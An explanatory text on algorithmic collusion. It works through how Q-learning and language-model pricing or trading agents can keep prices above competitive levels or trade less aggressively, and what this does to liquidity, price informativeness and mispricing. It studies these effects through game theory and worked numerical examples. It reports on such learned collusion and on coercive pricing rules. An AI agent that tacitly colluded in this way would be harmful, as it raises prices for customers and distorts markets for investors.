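# Tacit collusion among AI pricing and trading agents, and its effects on liquidity, price informativeness and mispricing

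## What tacit collusion is, how the algorithms learn, and how market quality is measured

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms keep their profits above the competitive level through their conduct alone, without any agreement or communication. Economists long studied it as human behavior. Sellers now leave much of their pricing to software, as trading firms do with placing orders, and some of these programs learn by trial and error. Although each is designed only to increase its owner's profit, a group of them can settle on higher prices than competition would produce or, in a financial market, on smaller orders. Researchers call this algorithmic collusion. Shoppers pay for it directly, but in a financial market the harm spreads further, because other people use the market price to judge what an asset is worth and count on being able to buy or sell it cheaply.

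### Cartels, tacit collusion and ordinary high prices

In explicit collusion, of which the cartel is the familiar case, firms deal with each other directly and agree on a price or a level of output. *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) gives the example of two widget merchants who meet in a tavern to discuss raising their prices together. Software can help firms carry out such an agreement. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) mentions a British case in which a cartel of poster retailers used simple pricing programs to coordinate their prices on Amazon. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2017) points out that using software changes little legally, because people made the agreement and the program only executed it.

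In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high without meeting to agree on them. For example, suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each manager can see the other's sign and expects any morning price cut to be matched by noon, so neither cuts. Bichler and colleagues quote a 2017 OECD definition, in which competitors maintain the outcome "by recognizing their mutual interdependence" while each independently chooses the strategy that maximises its own profit. Lawyers also call this conscious parallelism. It is legal in most countries because a breach of competition law generally requires an agreement or communication.

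The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) lists three ways software can help rivals coordinate. It can police an explicit agreement, come from a common supplier whose program sets prices for several competitors, or learn by itself to avoid competing, without an agreement or a shared supplier.

A high price can also arise without collusion, so it has to be judged against a benchmark. When products differ, as two brands of running shoe do, each seller keeps some customers even if its rival is cheaper, and ordinary competition leaves prices above cost. In the market simulated in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the price-cost margin is about 47% under competition and roughly twice that under full collusion.

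### Two benchmarks and the collusion index

In an invented example, two sellers make similar goods at a cost of €2 a unit. Each seller's daily sales are 26 units, minus twice its own price in euros, plus its rival's price. If both charge €10, each sells 16 units and earns €128. This is the competitive benchmark, which economists call the one-shot Nash equilibrium: neither seller can earn more in the current period by changing its price alone. If the two acted as a single company, they would charge €14, sell 12 units each and earn €144 each. This is the cartel benchmark, the outcome with the highest joint profit. Prices and profits above the competitive benchmark are called supra-competitive.

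The collusion index, written Δ, places an observed profit on the scale between them:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. Names vary: for Calvano and colleagues it is the "average profit gain".

| Prices charged | Profit of seller A | Profit of seller B | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 and €10 | €128 | €128 | 0 |
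| €12 and €12 | €140 | €140 | 0.75 |
| €14 and €14 | €144 | €144 | 1 |
| €11 and €14 | €162 | €108 | 0.44 |

A price of €12 is halfway between the benchmarks but gives an index of 0.75, because joint profit flattens near its peak and the last increases up to the cartel price add little. The index measures profit, so at 0.75 prices may have risen much less than three-quarters of the way to the cartel price. Prices of €11 and €14 give 0.44 even though seller B earns less than it would under competition, because the index averages over the two firms. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) also computes the ratio for each firm, which here would give about 2.1 for A and −1.25 for B.

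### Why a high index alone does not prove collusion

When both sellers charge €14, either one can raise its daily profit from €144 to €162 by dropping its price to €11 while its rival stays at €14. A high index therefore doesn't explain why neither seller cuts its price.

Retaliation is one possible deterrent to undercutting. In punishment-based collusion, a firm that undercuts its rivals provokes a response that later costs it more than it gained. This can work even when firms cannot see each other's moves. Under a price-trigger strategy, firms cooperate until the market price moves past a threshold, take that as a sign that one of them has undercut the others, and then compete hard for a time.

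Collusion can also arise from learning bias, without any punishment. The programs underestimate the value of the competitive action, so they seldom try it and never gather the experience that would correct the estimate. In a passage on German petrol stations, the OECD note distinguishes pricing programs that fail to learn to compete from those that learn how not to compete. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) applies both ideas to securities trading, calling collusion through price triggers "artificial intelligence" and collusion through learning bias "artificial stupidity".

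Even rounding prices can raise the index. Suppose the two sellers in the example can charge only €9.50, €10.50, €11.50 and so on. Both can settle at €10.50, where neither can earn more by changing its price alone, and the index is then 0.23. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, rounding the competitive price up would by itself put the index near 0.12, and rounding it down would put it near −0.02.

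To tell punishment from bias, a researcher has to examine the strategies the programs have learned, not just their profits. The direct way is to force one program to cut its price and record what the others do in the following periods. A program with no memory of past prices cannot respond to a cut, so punishment cannot explain its profits. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) takes a more statistical approach, building a graph from the actions that the trained programs prefer and checking how measures of the graph's shape relate to the index.

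Not everyone agrees that both kinds count as collusion. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in reserving the term for a scheme of reward and punishment. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) also requires punishment, and requires that a third party, such as customers, be worse off than under competition. Dou and colleagues use a broader definition, under which profits must exceed the competitive level and each trader must be able to make a short-term gain at the others' expense. Learning bias meets this definition, though they concede that it might not meet the one used by Calvano and colleagues. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Brown (2025) rejects the word altogether, asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" His objection applies to the everyday sense of the word but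 not to the economic definitions, which concern profits and behaviour, not intent.

Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly drop an algorithm that grossly fails to optimise, so learning failures should be of little concern to competition authorities. This is persuasive for a shop with steady demand, but less so for a trading desk, where the profit on any single order depends mostly on luck and the owner may be unable to tell that the program could earn more.

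### How Q-learning works

Studies of algorithmic collusion most often use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries actions, observes the rewards and comes to favour the actions that have produced higher rewards.

The program stores what it has learned in a table. Each row is a state, which is what the program can observe when it chooses an action. In a pricing game, the state is usually the last period's prices. Each column is an action, such as a price from a fixed list. Each cell holds a number, Q, which is the program's running estimate of the total profit from taking that action in that state and choosing well from then on, with later profit discounted. Calvano and colleagues use two sellers with 15 possible prices each and a memory of one period, which gives 225 states and a table of 3,375 cells. In the trading version of Dou and colleagues, the action is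 a quantity to buy or sell, and the state consists of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value.

After each period the program rewrites one cell:

Q ← (1 − α) × Q + α × (reward + δ × best Q in the next state)

The learning rate α is the weight on the newest result, and the discount factor δ is the weight on the future. Suppose α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95, and both sellers from the earlier example charged €12 yesterday. In that row the cell for "charge €12 again" holds 2,800, which is what €140 a day for ever is worth at this discount factor. The cell for "cut to €11" holds 2,810. The program picks the higher number and cuts. If the rival stays at €12, the cut earns €144. It also moves the program into a new state, "own price €11, rival's price €12", and the highest number in that row happens to be 2,700. The update is

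0.9 × 2,810 + 0.1 × (144 + 0.95 × 2,700) = 2,529 + 270.9 = 2,799.9

The value in the cell for cutting the price is now slightly lower than the value in the cell for holding it. The next time both sellers have charged €12, the program will favor holding, even though the cut earned €4 more on the day it was made than holding would have.

The program's update is the same whether 2,700 is accurate or too low. The estimate may be accurate if the rival responds to a price cut with a spell of low prices, in which case the program has learned to avoid punishment. If the rival would have done nothing, and the program has visited that row rarely or at unlucky moments, the estimate is too low and the program has learned a mistake.

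A program that always picked the action with the highest Q would never learn the value of the others, so the designer makes it explore. The usual rule, called ε-greedy, has the program pick an action at random with probability ε and otherwise take the one with the highest Q. The probability shrinks over time. Calvano and colleagues set ε = e^(−βt), where t counts the periods. With β at 0.000004, a value they use for much of their analysis, about two choices in three are still random after 100,000 periods, and fewer than one in fifty after a million. By then the program tries almost nothing except actions that already have a high Q. An action whose Q is too low keeps that value, because a cell changes only when the program tries that action in that state.

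Dou and colleagues call the learning rate, α, the forgetting rate, because a high α gives recent chance results more weight than older experience. At an α of 0.1, a result keeps about a tenth of its original weight after 22 further updates of the same cell. With a lower α, the algorithm averages over more experience but needs far more periods to finish learning.

Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy for a single program in an environment that does not change. No such general guarantee exists when two programs learn at once, because each keeps changing the other's environment. Researchers have to run the programs to find out whether they settle, and on what policies. Some studies use a simpler, stateless version of Q-learning, in which the table has only one row and the program cannot condition its choice on a rival's past actions.

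Whether real firms use Q-learning is less clear. Dou and colleagues describe it as widely adopted in practice, while Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that it matters much for pricing. Firms rarely disclose which algorithms they use. Q-learning appeals to researchers because it has few settings and anyone can inspect the finished table.

### How a language-model agent differs

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. To make it a pricing or trading agent, someone gives it written instructions ("maximise long-run profit") along with recent prices and profits, and takes the next price or order from its reply. The model typically has no training in the market. A Q-learning program starts from random choices and may need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, whereas a language model can use what it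 learned from text to name a plausible price in the first period. It adapts only by reading the history it is given, and rewording the instructions may change what it does. Unlike a Q-learning program, it has no table of values to inspect afterwards. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2025), such agents are gaining ground with businesses because they are much cheaper and more accessible than other models.

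### Who trades in an asset market

Models of trading usually start with three kinds of participant. Informed traders know more about an asset's value than other participants do; the standard example is a hedge fund with a good forecast. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, such as needing cash or having to rebalance a portfolio. Market makers are dealers who quote a price at which they will buy, the bid, and a higher price at which they will sell, the ask. The difference is the bid-ask spread.

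Part of the spread pays the market maker for adverse selection, the risk of losing money to traders who know more. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces the idea to a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. In a simple example, an asset will turn out to be worth €90 or €110 with equal probability. One order in five comes from an informed trader who already knows which, and the rest come from noise traders who buy or sell at random. A buy order raises the probability of €110 to 60%, which makes the asset worth €102 on average. A market maker who has to break even therefore asks €102 and, by the same reasoning, bids €98. At the €102 ask, it loses €8 to each informed buyer and earns €2 on average from each noise buyer, and it breaks even because there are four noise buyers for every informed one.

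The €4 spread is thus the competitive benchmark in this example. If market makers quoted €97 and €103, they would make a profit. Someone who saw only the €6 spread could not tell whether it came from weak competition or from a larger share of informed orders. If three in ten orders were informed, competitive market makers would quote a €6 spread and earn no profit.

Informed traders face a different problem, because their own orders reveal some of what they know. In another model from 1985, by Albert Kyle, the market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price from that total, so noise orders partly hide the informed trader's orders. The more the informed buy, the further the price moves against them. Suppose two traders know an asset is worth €112 while everyone else expects €100, and each unit of net buying raises the price by 10 cents. If they compete, each buys 40 units,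 the price rises to €108 and each earns €160. If they acted as one firm, each would buy 30 units, the price would rise only to €106 and each would earn €180. This example leaves out the noise orders, which average zero, and holds the market maker's pricing rule fixed. Informed traders therefore collude by trading less aggressively on what they know.

### Liquidity, price informativeness and mispricing

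Liquidity is how cheaply people can trade an asset and how little their trades move its price. Researchers measure it by the bid-ask spread, by how far an order moves the price or, as Dou and colleagues do, by how little a noise trader's order changes the market maker's inventory. These measures can disagree, because a market with a narrow spread for small orders can still have sharp price moves when a large order arrives. When liquidity worsens, those who have to trade pay more, including savers who need cash and pension funds that have to rebalance.

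Price informativeness is how much of the informed traders' private knowledge an outsider can work out from prices or order flow. In the example above, collusion cuts informed orders from 80 units to 60 while the noise stays the same, so an outsider can learn less. This hurts those who rely on the price because they have no research of their own, such as small investors, lenders and company managers.

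Mispricing is the gap between the expected price, with the noise averaged out, and the asset's fundamental value. It differs from low informativeness because a price can be wrong and still reveal the value. If a price always moved exactly half as far as the value, it would be wrong nearly every time, but anyone who knew the rule could double the movement to find the value. In the example, the gap is €4 when the informed traders compete and €6 when they collude. The traders who sell to them lose €320 under competition and €360 under collusion, even though they sell fewer units under collusion.

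## Theory: how sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

When two sellers share a market at a high price, either can earn more today by undercutting the other. If the market opened only once, both would undercut and the price would fall to the competitive benchmark. Sellers who meet every day have to weigh today's gain against how the rival may respond tomorrow.

### How patient the sellers have to be

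Suppose two sellers each earn €12 a day when both price high and €8 when both price low. If only one prices low, it earns €18 that day and the other earns less than €8. So on any single day, a seller earns more by pricing low, whatever the rival does.

Now let both sellers follow a rule: price high as long as nobody has ever priced low, and after any low price, price low for ever. The discount factor δ is what a euro earned tomorrow is worth today. A seller who keeps to the rule earns €12 every day, which is worth 12/(1 − δ). One who undercuts earns €18 once and €8 a day from then on. Keeping to the rule is at least as profitable if

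12/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 8δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 12 ≥ 18 − 10δ, so collusion holds if δ is at least 0.6. In general, the threshold is

(undercutting profit − collusive profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit)

The threat is credible because a seller that expects its rival to price low can do no better than price low too. The punishment doesn't have to last forever. One day of low prices costs at most €4, which is too little to deter a €6 gain, but two days are enough if δ is at least 0.82.

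A discount factor of 0.6 would mean extreme impatience for a shop that reprices daily. At 5% annual interest, the daily discount factor is above 0.999. In practice, the number of sellers or the time they take to notice a price cut threatens collusion more often than impatience does.

If four sellers split the same total profits, each earns €6 a day when all price high and €4 when all price low, while a lone undercutter still earns €18. The one-day gain from undercutting doubles to €12 and the daily loss from a price war halves to €2, so the threshold rises to 0.86. Slow detection also raises the threshold. If rivals take k days to react, the undercutter earns €18 on each of those days, and the condition for two sellers becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.6.

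| Number of sellers | Rivals react after 1 day | After 2 days | After 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) shows that sellers are often most tempted to undercut when demand is high. If a one-day boom doubled all of that day's profits, undercutting would gain a seller €12, while the later punishment would cost no more than before. Two sellers would then need a δ of at least 0.75 to keep the price high that day.

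By this reasoning, software that reads rivals' prices every few minutes and responds immediately makes collusion easier, because a price cut earns little before rivals match it. This holds only if sellers can see each other's prices.

### Price wars that nobody caused

Many sellers cannot see what their rivals do. A chemical producer knows the market price and its own output, but not how much its rival has sold to private clients. When the price falls, the producer cannot tell whether its rival sold more or demand was weak.

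*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how collusion can survive when firms can't tell whether a low price comes from weak demand or from a rival's overproduction. Firms make an identical product and choose how much to produce, and the price depends on total output and a random demand shock that no firm observes. Under the firms' price-trigger strategy, they hold output down until the price falls below a trigger level, then fight a price war by producing the competitive quantity for a fixed number of periods. A firm that overproduces sells more now but raises the chance of a price war. The trigger price and the length of the war must be set so that the gain from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from making a war more likely.

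In equilibrium no firm cheats by overproducing, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms know this but still start the price war, because if they did not respond to a low price whenever they believed weak demand had caused it, each firm could overproduce without risking a price war and would start doing so.

Suppose that neither of the two sellers in the earlier example sees the other's price, that δ is 0.95, and that on any day a public signal falls below the trigger with probability 10% if both price high and 40% if one of them undercuts. Price wars then have to last at least 15 days to deter undercutting. In present value, collusion would be worth €80 more to each seller than competition if they had perfect information, but it is worth only about €40 more with the noisy signal, because false alarms start price wars when neither seller has undercut.

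In Green and Porter's model, recurrent price wars can be part of a stable collusive scheme. Economists had often interpreted a sharp price drop followed by a recovery as a cartel breaking down and re-forming, and some concluded that such markets needed no intervention. Green and Porter considered the American rail freight industry of the 1880s a good fit for their model. With figures close to Porter's estimates for that industry, a price war would break out about once a year and last ten weeks.

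The model requires a stable industry in which all firms watch the same public signal and cannot single out a suspected cheat for punishment. Green and Porter thought it logically possible for firms to arrive at such a scheme tacitly, but doubted that they would because it is complex and needs close coordination. They therefore assumed an explicit agreement.

### When noise rules collusion out

With perfect information, shortening the time between decisions has the same effect as making the sellers more patient. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that the two effects can differ when information is noisy. Greater patience, modeled as a lower interest rate, always helps cooperation, but when the rate is already low, letting the partners act more often or giving them their information sooner hurts it.

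Their result depends on the kind of news that arrives. Suppose news comes as occasional separate events. If an event suggests cheating, such as a customer mentioning a secret discount, the partners can punish when it occurs, and some cooperation survives however often they act. If an event suggests honest behaviour, they can punish only when none occurs. Over a very short period, there is usually no event even when everyone is honest, so almost every punishment would be a mistake and cooperation collapses.

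*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) gives conditions under which two firms cannot collude. The firms must receive noisy information continuously, without sudden events, and be able to respond to it quickly. The information must also depend only on total supply, so that it never shows which firm overproduced.

The proof compares how acting more often affects the gain from cheating for one period and the chance of starting a price war by mistake. If the firms adjust output a hundred times as often, the gain falls by a factor of a hundred. The chance of a mistaken price war falls only about tenfold, because each decision rests on a much shorter and noisier stretch of prices. False alarms therefore use up more and more of the collusive profit as the firms act more often, until in the limit no collusive profit is left.

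Judging each other on the monthly average price instead of daily prices would not solve this problem, because the firms can still react during the month. If prices are high for the first two weeks, a price war looks unlikely, so each firm expands production. Each would have to cut production to avert a war after two weeks of low prices, but it expects its rival to bear part of that cost. Both firms anticipate this and overproduce from the first day. Side payments don't help either, because the firms can't tell from a common price who should pay.

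Members of a cartel in lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, first agreed on a target price. When the price fell, they blamed one another but could not settle who was responsible. They then had their trade association collect each firm's output every month, and any firm that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. This let them identify who had oversold from monthly figures instead of relying on a continuous stream of noisy prices.

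The impossibility result gives little reason to think that online shops can't collude, because anyone can read their prices. Its conditions are closer to those of an anonymous asset market, where traders see a common price but not each other's orders. Even there, the proof requires continuous information and very fast responses. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that collusive profit is highest at an intermediate reaction speed, and that sufficiently patient firms can come close to full collusion if the time between decisions is fixed. When the signal does distinguish one firm's deviation from another's, patient firms can again sustain almost any mutually profitable outcome, as Levine and colleagues (1994) proved in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*.

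### Committing to a pricing rule

The theory so far applies to any seller, human or not. A pricing program also lets a seller commit to responding to a rival in a fixed way, which is hard for a human manager to do. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* describes a retailer whose software always stays $3 below its rival in a market where the competitive price would be $15. Such a rule can raise both sellers' prices, even though it looks like aggressive competition.

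In the market from the previous section, both sellers charge €10 and earn €128 under competition. Suppose that seller B installs a program that always charges €1 less than seller A. A used to lose two sales for each euro it added to its price, but now it loses only one, because B's price rises too. A's most profitable price becomes €13.50 and B's program charges €12.50, so A earns about €132 and B about €152. The collusion index is 0.89, although A is only maximising its profit for the day and neither seller is punishing the other.

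Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, built a general model prompted by price records from online retailers. Firms may differ in how often they can change prices, and each chooses a rule that sets its price as a function of its rivals' prices. The paper considers only equilibria in which firms respond to current conditions and do not punish rivals for past behaviour. Prices are still above the competitive benchmark.

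Speed alone is enough to raise prices slightly. Suppose B has no special rule and picks its best price after seeing A's, while A must keep its price fixed for the day. A knows that B will respond to any price cut, so A charges €10.57 and B charges €10.14. Both earn more than €128, and B, the faster and cheaper seller, earns more than A. In a letter to the UK competition authority, MacKay and Brown warn that investigators who look for stable, equal prices would miss such a market.

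The larger increase depends on B's commitment to its rule. With A at €13.50, B could earn about €5 more that day by dropping the rule and charging €10.88. If A expected B to do this, A would have no reason to charge €13.50. The result therefore applies to firms that leave a program running long enough for rivals to learn how it responds, and it weakens if a firm keeps overriding its program.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), by the same two economists, models a firm that designs its pricing rule to steer a rival that only maximises short-run profit. The firm chooses the best rule for itself among those that make the price it wants the rival's most profitable reply. Prices rise substantially even though the rival cannot collude. The economists call this coercion, and it is harder to describe as innocent than a program that merely reacts quickly.

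### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices could stay high even if a regulator banned every program that threatens its rivals.

The model has two sellers with no costs and a fixed number of customers. All customers buy from the cheaper seller, up to a maximum price of €1, so competition pushes the price down almost to zero. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which is guaranteed over a long run to earn on average nearly as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. The second seller draws its price at random each round from a fixed probability distribution and ignores everything the first seller does, so it cannot be threatening the first seller.

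Suppose the lottery makes every price between €0 and €1 equally likely. If the first seller charges p, it wins the customers with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at €0.50, so the first seller's no-regret program has to end up there, earning €0.25 on average. The random seller is cheaper half the time, and its price then averages €0.25, so it earns €0.125 on average. Customers pay an average of €0.375, but would have paid almost nothing under competition.

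A better lottery can raise prices further. In this one, the chance that the second seller draws a price above p is 1/(e × p), for any p between €0.37 and €1, where e is about 2.718. The first seller then earns the same €0.37 on average at every price in that range, and a slight adjustment to the lottery makes a price near the top its best choice. The second seller usually draws a lower price and also averages about €0.37, so customers pay about €0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this figure numerically, for lists of up to 200 possible prices, and have not proved it in general.

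Their strongest result applies when the first seller's program has a stricter guarantee, called no swap regret. This means that the program could not have earned meaningfully more by switching to another price every time it charged a particular one. Against such a program, a fixed lottery is the second seller's best choice among all algorithms. The first seller cannot improve on its own program either, apart from gains that become negligible over time. The outcome is therefore an equilibrium in which neither seller makes threats or fails to optimise, so it fits neither punishment-based nor learning-bias collusion. This contradicts the view of Calvano and colleagues that high prices without punishment must come from a failure to optimise.

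It matters that only one seller is learning. If both use no-swap-regret algorithms, or both use one of several common no-regret methods, prices converge to the competitive level. For the common methods, though, the number of rounds the proof allows for convergence grows very quickly with the number of possible prices, and exceeds 10^78 with just 20 prices. Convergence may be much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

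The claim of near-monopoly prices also depends on the second seller choosing a good lottery over prices. If the second seller does only as well as random pricing, the proof guarantees it only about 1% of monopoly revenue, though the calculation above suggests closer to 12%. The model also assumes that each seller can see the probability of every price the other might charge, which is much more than a shop can learn from a posted price.

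### Learners whose estimates move together

High prices can also arise when both sellers are learning and neither has any memory of past prices. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analysed two stateless Q-learning programs.

The game has two players with $2 each, who decide at the same time whether to invest the money in a shared pool or keep it. The pool grows by a factor of g, which is between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g at 1.8, each gets $3.60 if both invest and $2 if both keep. If only one invests, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. In a single round, a player always earns more by keeping the money, just as a seller earns more by undercutting. But in simulations with a high g, the programs invested most of the time.

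They do so in cycles. While both are investing, each updates its estimate for investing almost every round, and the estimate stays close to the value of joint investment. Now and then a program tries keeping, earns $3.80 and raises its estimate for keeping, until eventually one program switches. The other now gets $1.80 from investing and soon switches too. With both keeping, the estimate for keeping falls quickly. Neither program invests often, so the estimate for investing hardly changes and still reflects the time when both were investing. Both then go back to investing.

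Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs experiment independently, but each one's rewards depend on what both do, so their mistakes come to coincide. The high profits are a case of learning-bias collusion. An outside observer could mistake the cycle for punishment, because when one program defects, the other soon does too. A researcher who forces a price cut to test for retaliation should therefore stop the programs from learning first.

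The proof gives an exact threshold for exploration. If each program acts at random with probability ε, cooperation can last only when

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g = 1.8 the threshold is about 0.67, so even programs that explore half the time can become coupled. For g = 1.2, where cooperating brings little, it is about 0.18. Below the threshold, some starting estimates lead to lasting defection and others lead to cooperation at least half the time.

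To derive this result, Banchio and Mantegazza replace the programs' random jumps with a smooth average path, which is accurate when updates are small and frequent, and assume that both programs start with identical estimates. Otherwise the system can behave chaotically, though they report that it hovers around a similar outcome. Their formula for how long the programs cooperate also requires both to explore at the same rate, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations for unequal rates. The coupling disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, including those it did not take, because no estimate can then become outdated.

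Related models also produce high prices with other kinds of learning programs. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, the model of Hansen, Misra and Pai relies on the programs' experiments becoming coordinated. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), each firm cares only about its current profit and keeps revising a simple model of how its rival responds to prices.

### What the theory leaves open

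In the two-seller example, a discount factor above 0.6 makes permanent high prices an equilibrium, but pricing low every day is also an equilibrium, as are many outcomes in between. The folk theorem describes this range of equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin proved it for any two-player game with sufficiently patient players, but it does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach. Farrell points out in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"* that firms which deliberately adopt trigger strategies have to coordinate them carefully, and a proof that such strategies exist does not explain how rivals would settle on the same one without talking.

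The results on algorithms are more specific, but each covers a narrow class of programs. Two no-regret learners of the common kinds end up competing, while whether two stateless Q-learners cooperate depends on how much they explore and where they start. Q-learning programs that remember past prices, like those of Calvano and colleagues, could in principle learn to punish, fall into a coupled cycle or learn to compete. No result proved so far predicts which of these outcomes a given pair will reach.

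## Theory: what collusion among informed traders does to prices and liquidity

When informed traders collude by placing smaller orders, the effect on everyone else depends on how the market maker sets prices in response to orders. Economists usually analyze this with Kyle's 1985 model.

### How Kyle's market works

The model has one informed trader, a group of noise traders and a market maker. Trading takes place in four steps.

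1. The informed trader learns the asset's value, v. Everyone else knows only the average value, v̄, and how widely values vary around it.
2. The informed trader places an order x, which is positive for buying and negative for selling. The noise traders' orders add up to a random amount u.
3. The market maker sees only the total, y = x + u, and sets the price p equal to the asset's expected value given that total.
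4. The value becomes public, and the informed trader earns (v − p) × x.

Because the noise orders partly hide the informed one, the market maker moves the price in proportion to the total:

p = v̄ + λy

The price impact, λ, is how many euros the price rises for each additional unit of net buying. Noise orders average zero, so the informed trader expects an order of x to earn (v − v̄ − λx) × x. Expected profit is highest at x = (v − v̄)/(2λ), which on average moves the price halfway from v̄ to the true value, v.

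The market maker needs a λ that is still right after the informed trader responds to it. If values and noise orders both follow a bell curve, with standard deviations σ_v and σ_u, that λ is σ_v/(2σ_u). Suppose the asset's value averages €100, σ_v is €10 and σ_u is 100 units. Then λ is 5 cents per unit. A trader who knows the asset is worth €112 buys 120 units, and on average the price rises to €106 and the trader earns €720. If σ_u is only 10 units, λ is 50 cents per unit. The trader then buys 12 units, and on average the price again rises to €106 but the profit is €72.

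In Kyle's market, less noise lowers the informed trader's profit without making the price more revealing, because the trader's orders shrink in proportion to the noise. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) proves a general version of this result for several informed traders. Making the market deeper rescales every order but doesn't change prices or the collusion index of any equilibrium, collusive or not. The paper computes this index from how heavily the traders trade.

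Kyle also solved a version with a series of auctions and showed that it approaches continuous trading as the time between auctions shrinks. Many variations of the model have no simple algebraic solution. *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model* (2020) trained neural networks to reproduce the single-auction equilibrium, then used them to search for equilibria in such variations.

### Adding rivals and investors who ignore the news

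Dou and colleagues extend the model to two or more informed traders, who all know v exactly and meet again every period. Each period has a new asset that expires when the period ends, such as an option on its last day. In Dou and colleagues' interpretation, a fund's research team has already produced the forecast, and the trading algorithm only decides how much to buy or sell.

They also add information-insensitive investors, who do not react to news about the current asset and simply sell when the price is above average and buy when it is below. These could be small investors following price charts, or pension funds that buy more of a hedge when it is cheap. Their total order is

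z = −ξ(p − v̄)

so ξ is the number of units they sell for each euro by which the price exceeds v̄.

The market maker takes the other side of whatever is left and ends up holding −(y + z) units. It wants to avoid both a large inventory and a price far from the asset's value, so it chooses p to minimise the expected value of

(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²

where θ is the weight on pricing errors. The solution again has the form p = v̄ + λy, now with

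λ = (ξ + θγ)/(ξ² + θ)

Here γ is how much the market maker raises its estimate of the value for each extra unit of net buying. If ξ is zero, λ equals γ, as in Kyle's model. If ξ is large, λ is close to 1/ξ. At that price impact, information-insensitive investors absorb the whole order flow and the market maker holds almost nothing.

Let I be the number of informed traders. If they compete, each takes the others' orders as given and trades

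(v − v̄)/[(I + 1)λ]

In a cartel, they split the order that a single informed trader would place, so each trades

(v − v̄)/(2Iλ)

The competitive orders together close I/(I + 1) of the gap between v̄ and v, while the cartel closes only half of it, however many members it has. With nine traders, competition would close nine tenths of the gap.

Dou and colleagues turn the three measures of market quality into formulas, where X is the informed traders' total order:

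- Price informativeness is var(X)/var(u), the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of noise orders.
- Liquidity is 1 divided by the change in the size of the market maker's inventory when noise traders buy one more unit.
- Mispricing is |E[p | v] − v|, the distance between the value and the price that traders who know it would expect.

### A cartel of two, worked through

The following figures are an illustrative calculation from these formulas, not results from Dou and colleagues. They are based on the earlier example, in which two traders know that an asset is worth €112 while everyone else expects €100. The calculation assumes that ξ is 10, so λ is about 10 cents, and that there is very little noise.

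| | Competition | Cartel | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order per trader | 40 units | 30 units | down a quarter |
| Expected price | €108 | €106 | |
| Profit per trader | €160 | €180 | up 12.5% |
| Share of the value gap missing from the price | 1/3 | 1/2 | up by half |
| Price informativeness | | | falls to 9/16 |
| Liquidity, as the paper measures it | | | halves |

For any gap g between v and v̄, a competing trader earns g/3 on each of g/(3λ) units, for a total of g²/(9λ). A cartel member earns g/2 on each of g/(4λ) units, for a total of g²/(8λ), which is 12.5% more. Informed orders are three-quarters of their competitive size at every v, so their variance falls to (3/4)² = 9/16 of its competitive level, while the variance of noise orders stays the same.

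Liquidity takes another step. Because z = −ξλy, the market maker's inventory changes by |1 − ξλ| for each unit of noise buying. Substituting the formula for λ turns this into

θ|1 − ξγ|/(ξ² + θ)

With hardly any noise, the market maker can work out the value from the total order. When the traders compete, a total order of 80 units implies a gap of €12, so γ is 0.15 and |1 − ξγ| is 0.5. When they form a cartel, an order of 60 units implies the same gap, so γ is 0.2 and |1 − ξγ| is 1. The cartel therefore doubles the inventory response and halves the liquidity measure.

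The amounts behind this halving are tiny. With ξ at 500 and θ at 0.1, values that Dou and colleagues use in their main simulations, the market maker's inventory changes by about two ten-millionths of a unit for each unit of noise buying under competition, and by four ten-millionths under a cartel. The price impact λ stays at about 1/ξ in both cases, so noise traders' average loss per period, λσ_u², barely changes. The information-insensitive investors pay for the collusion, because they sell at €106 instead of €108.

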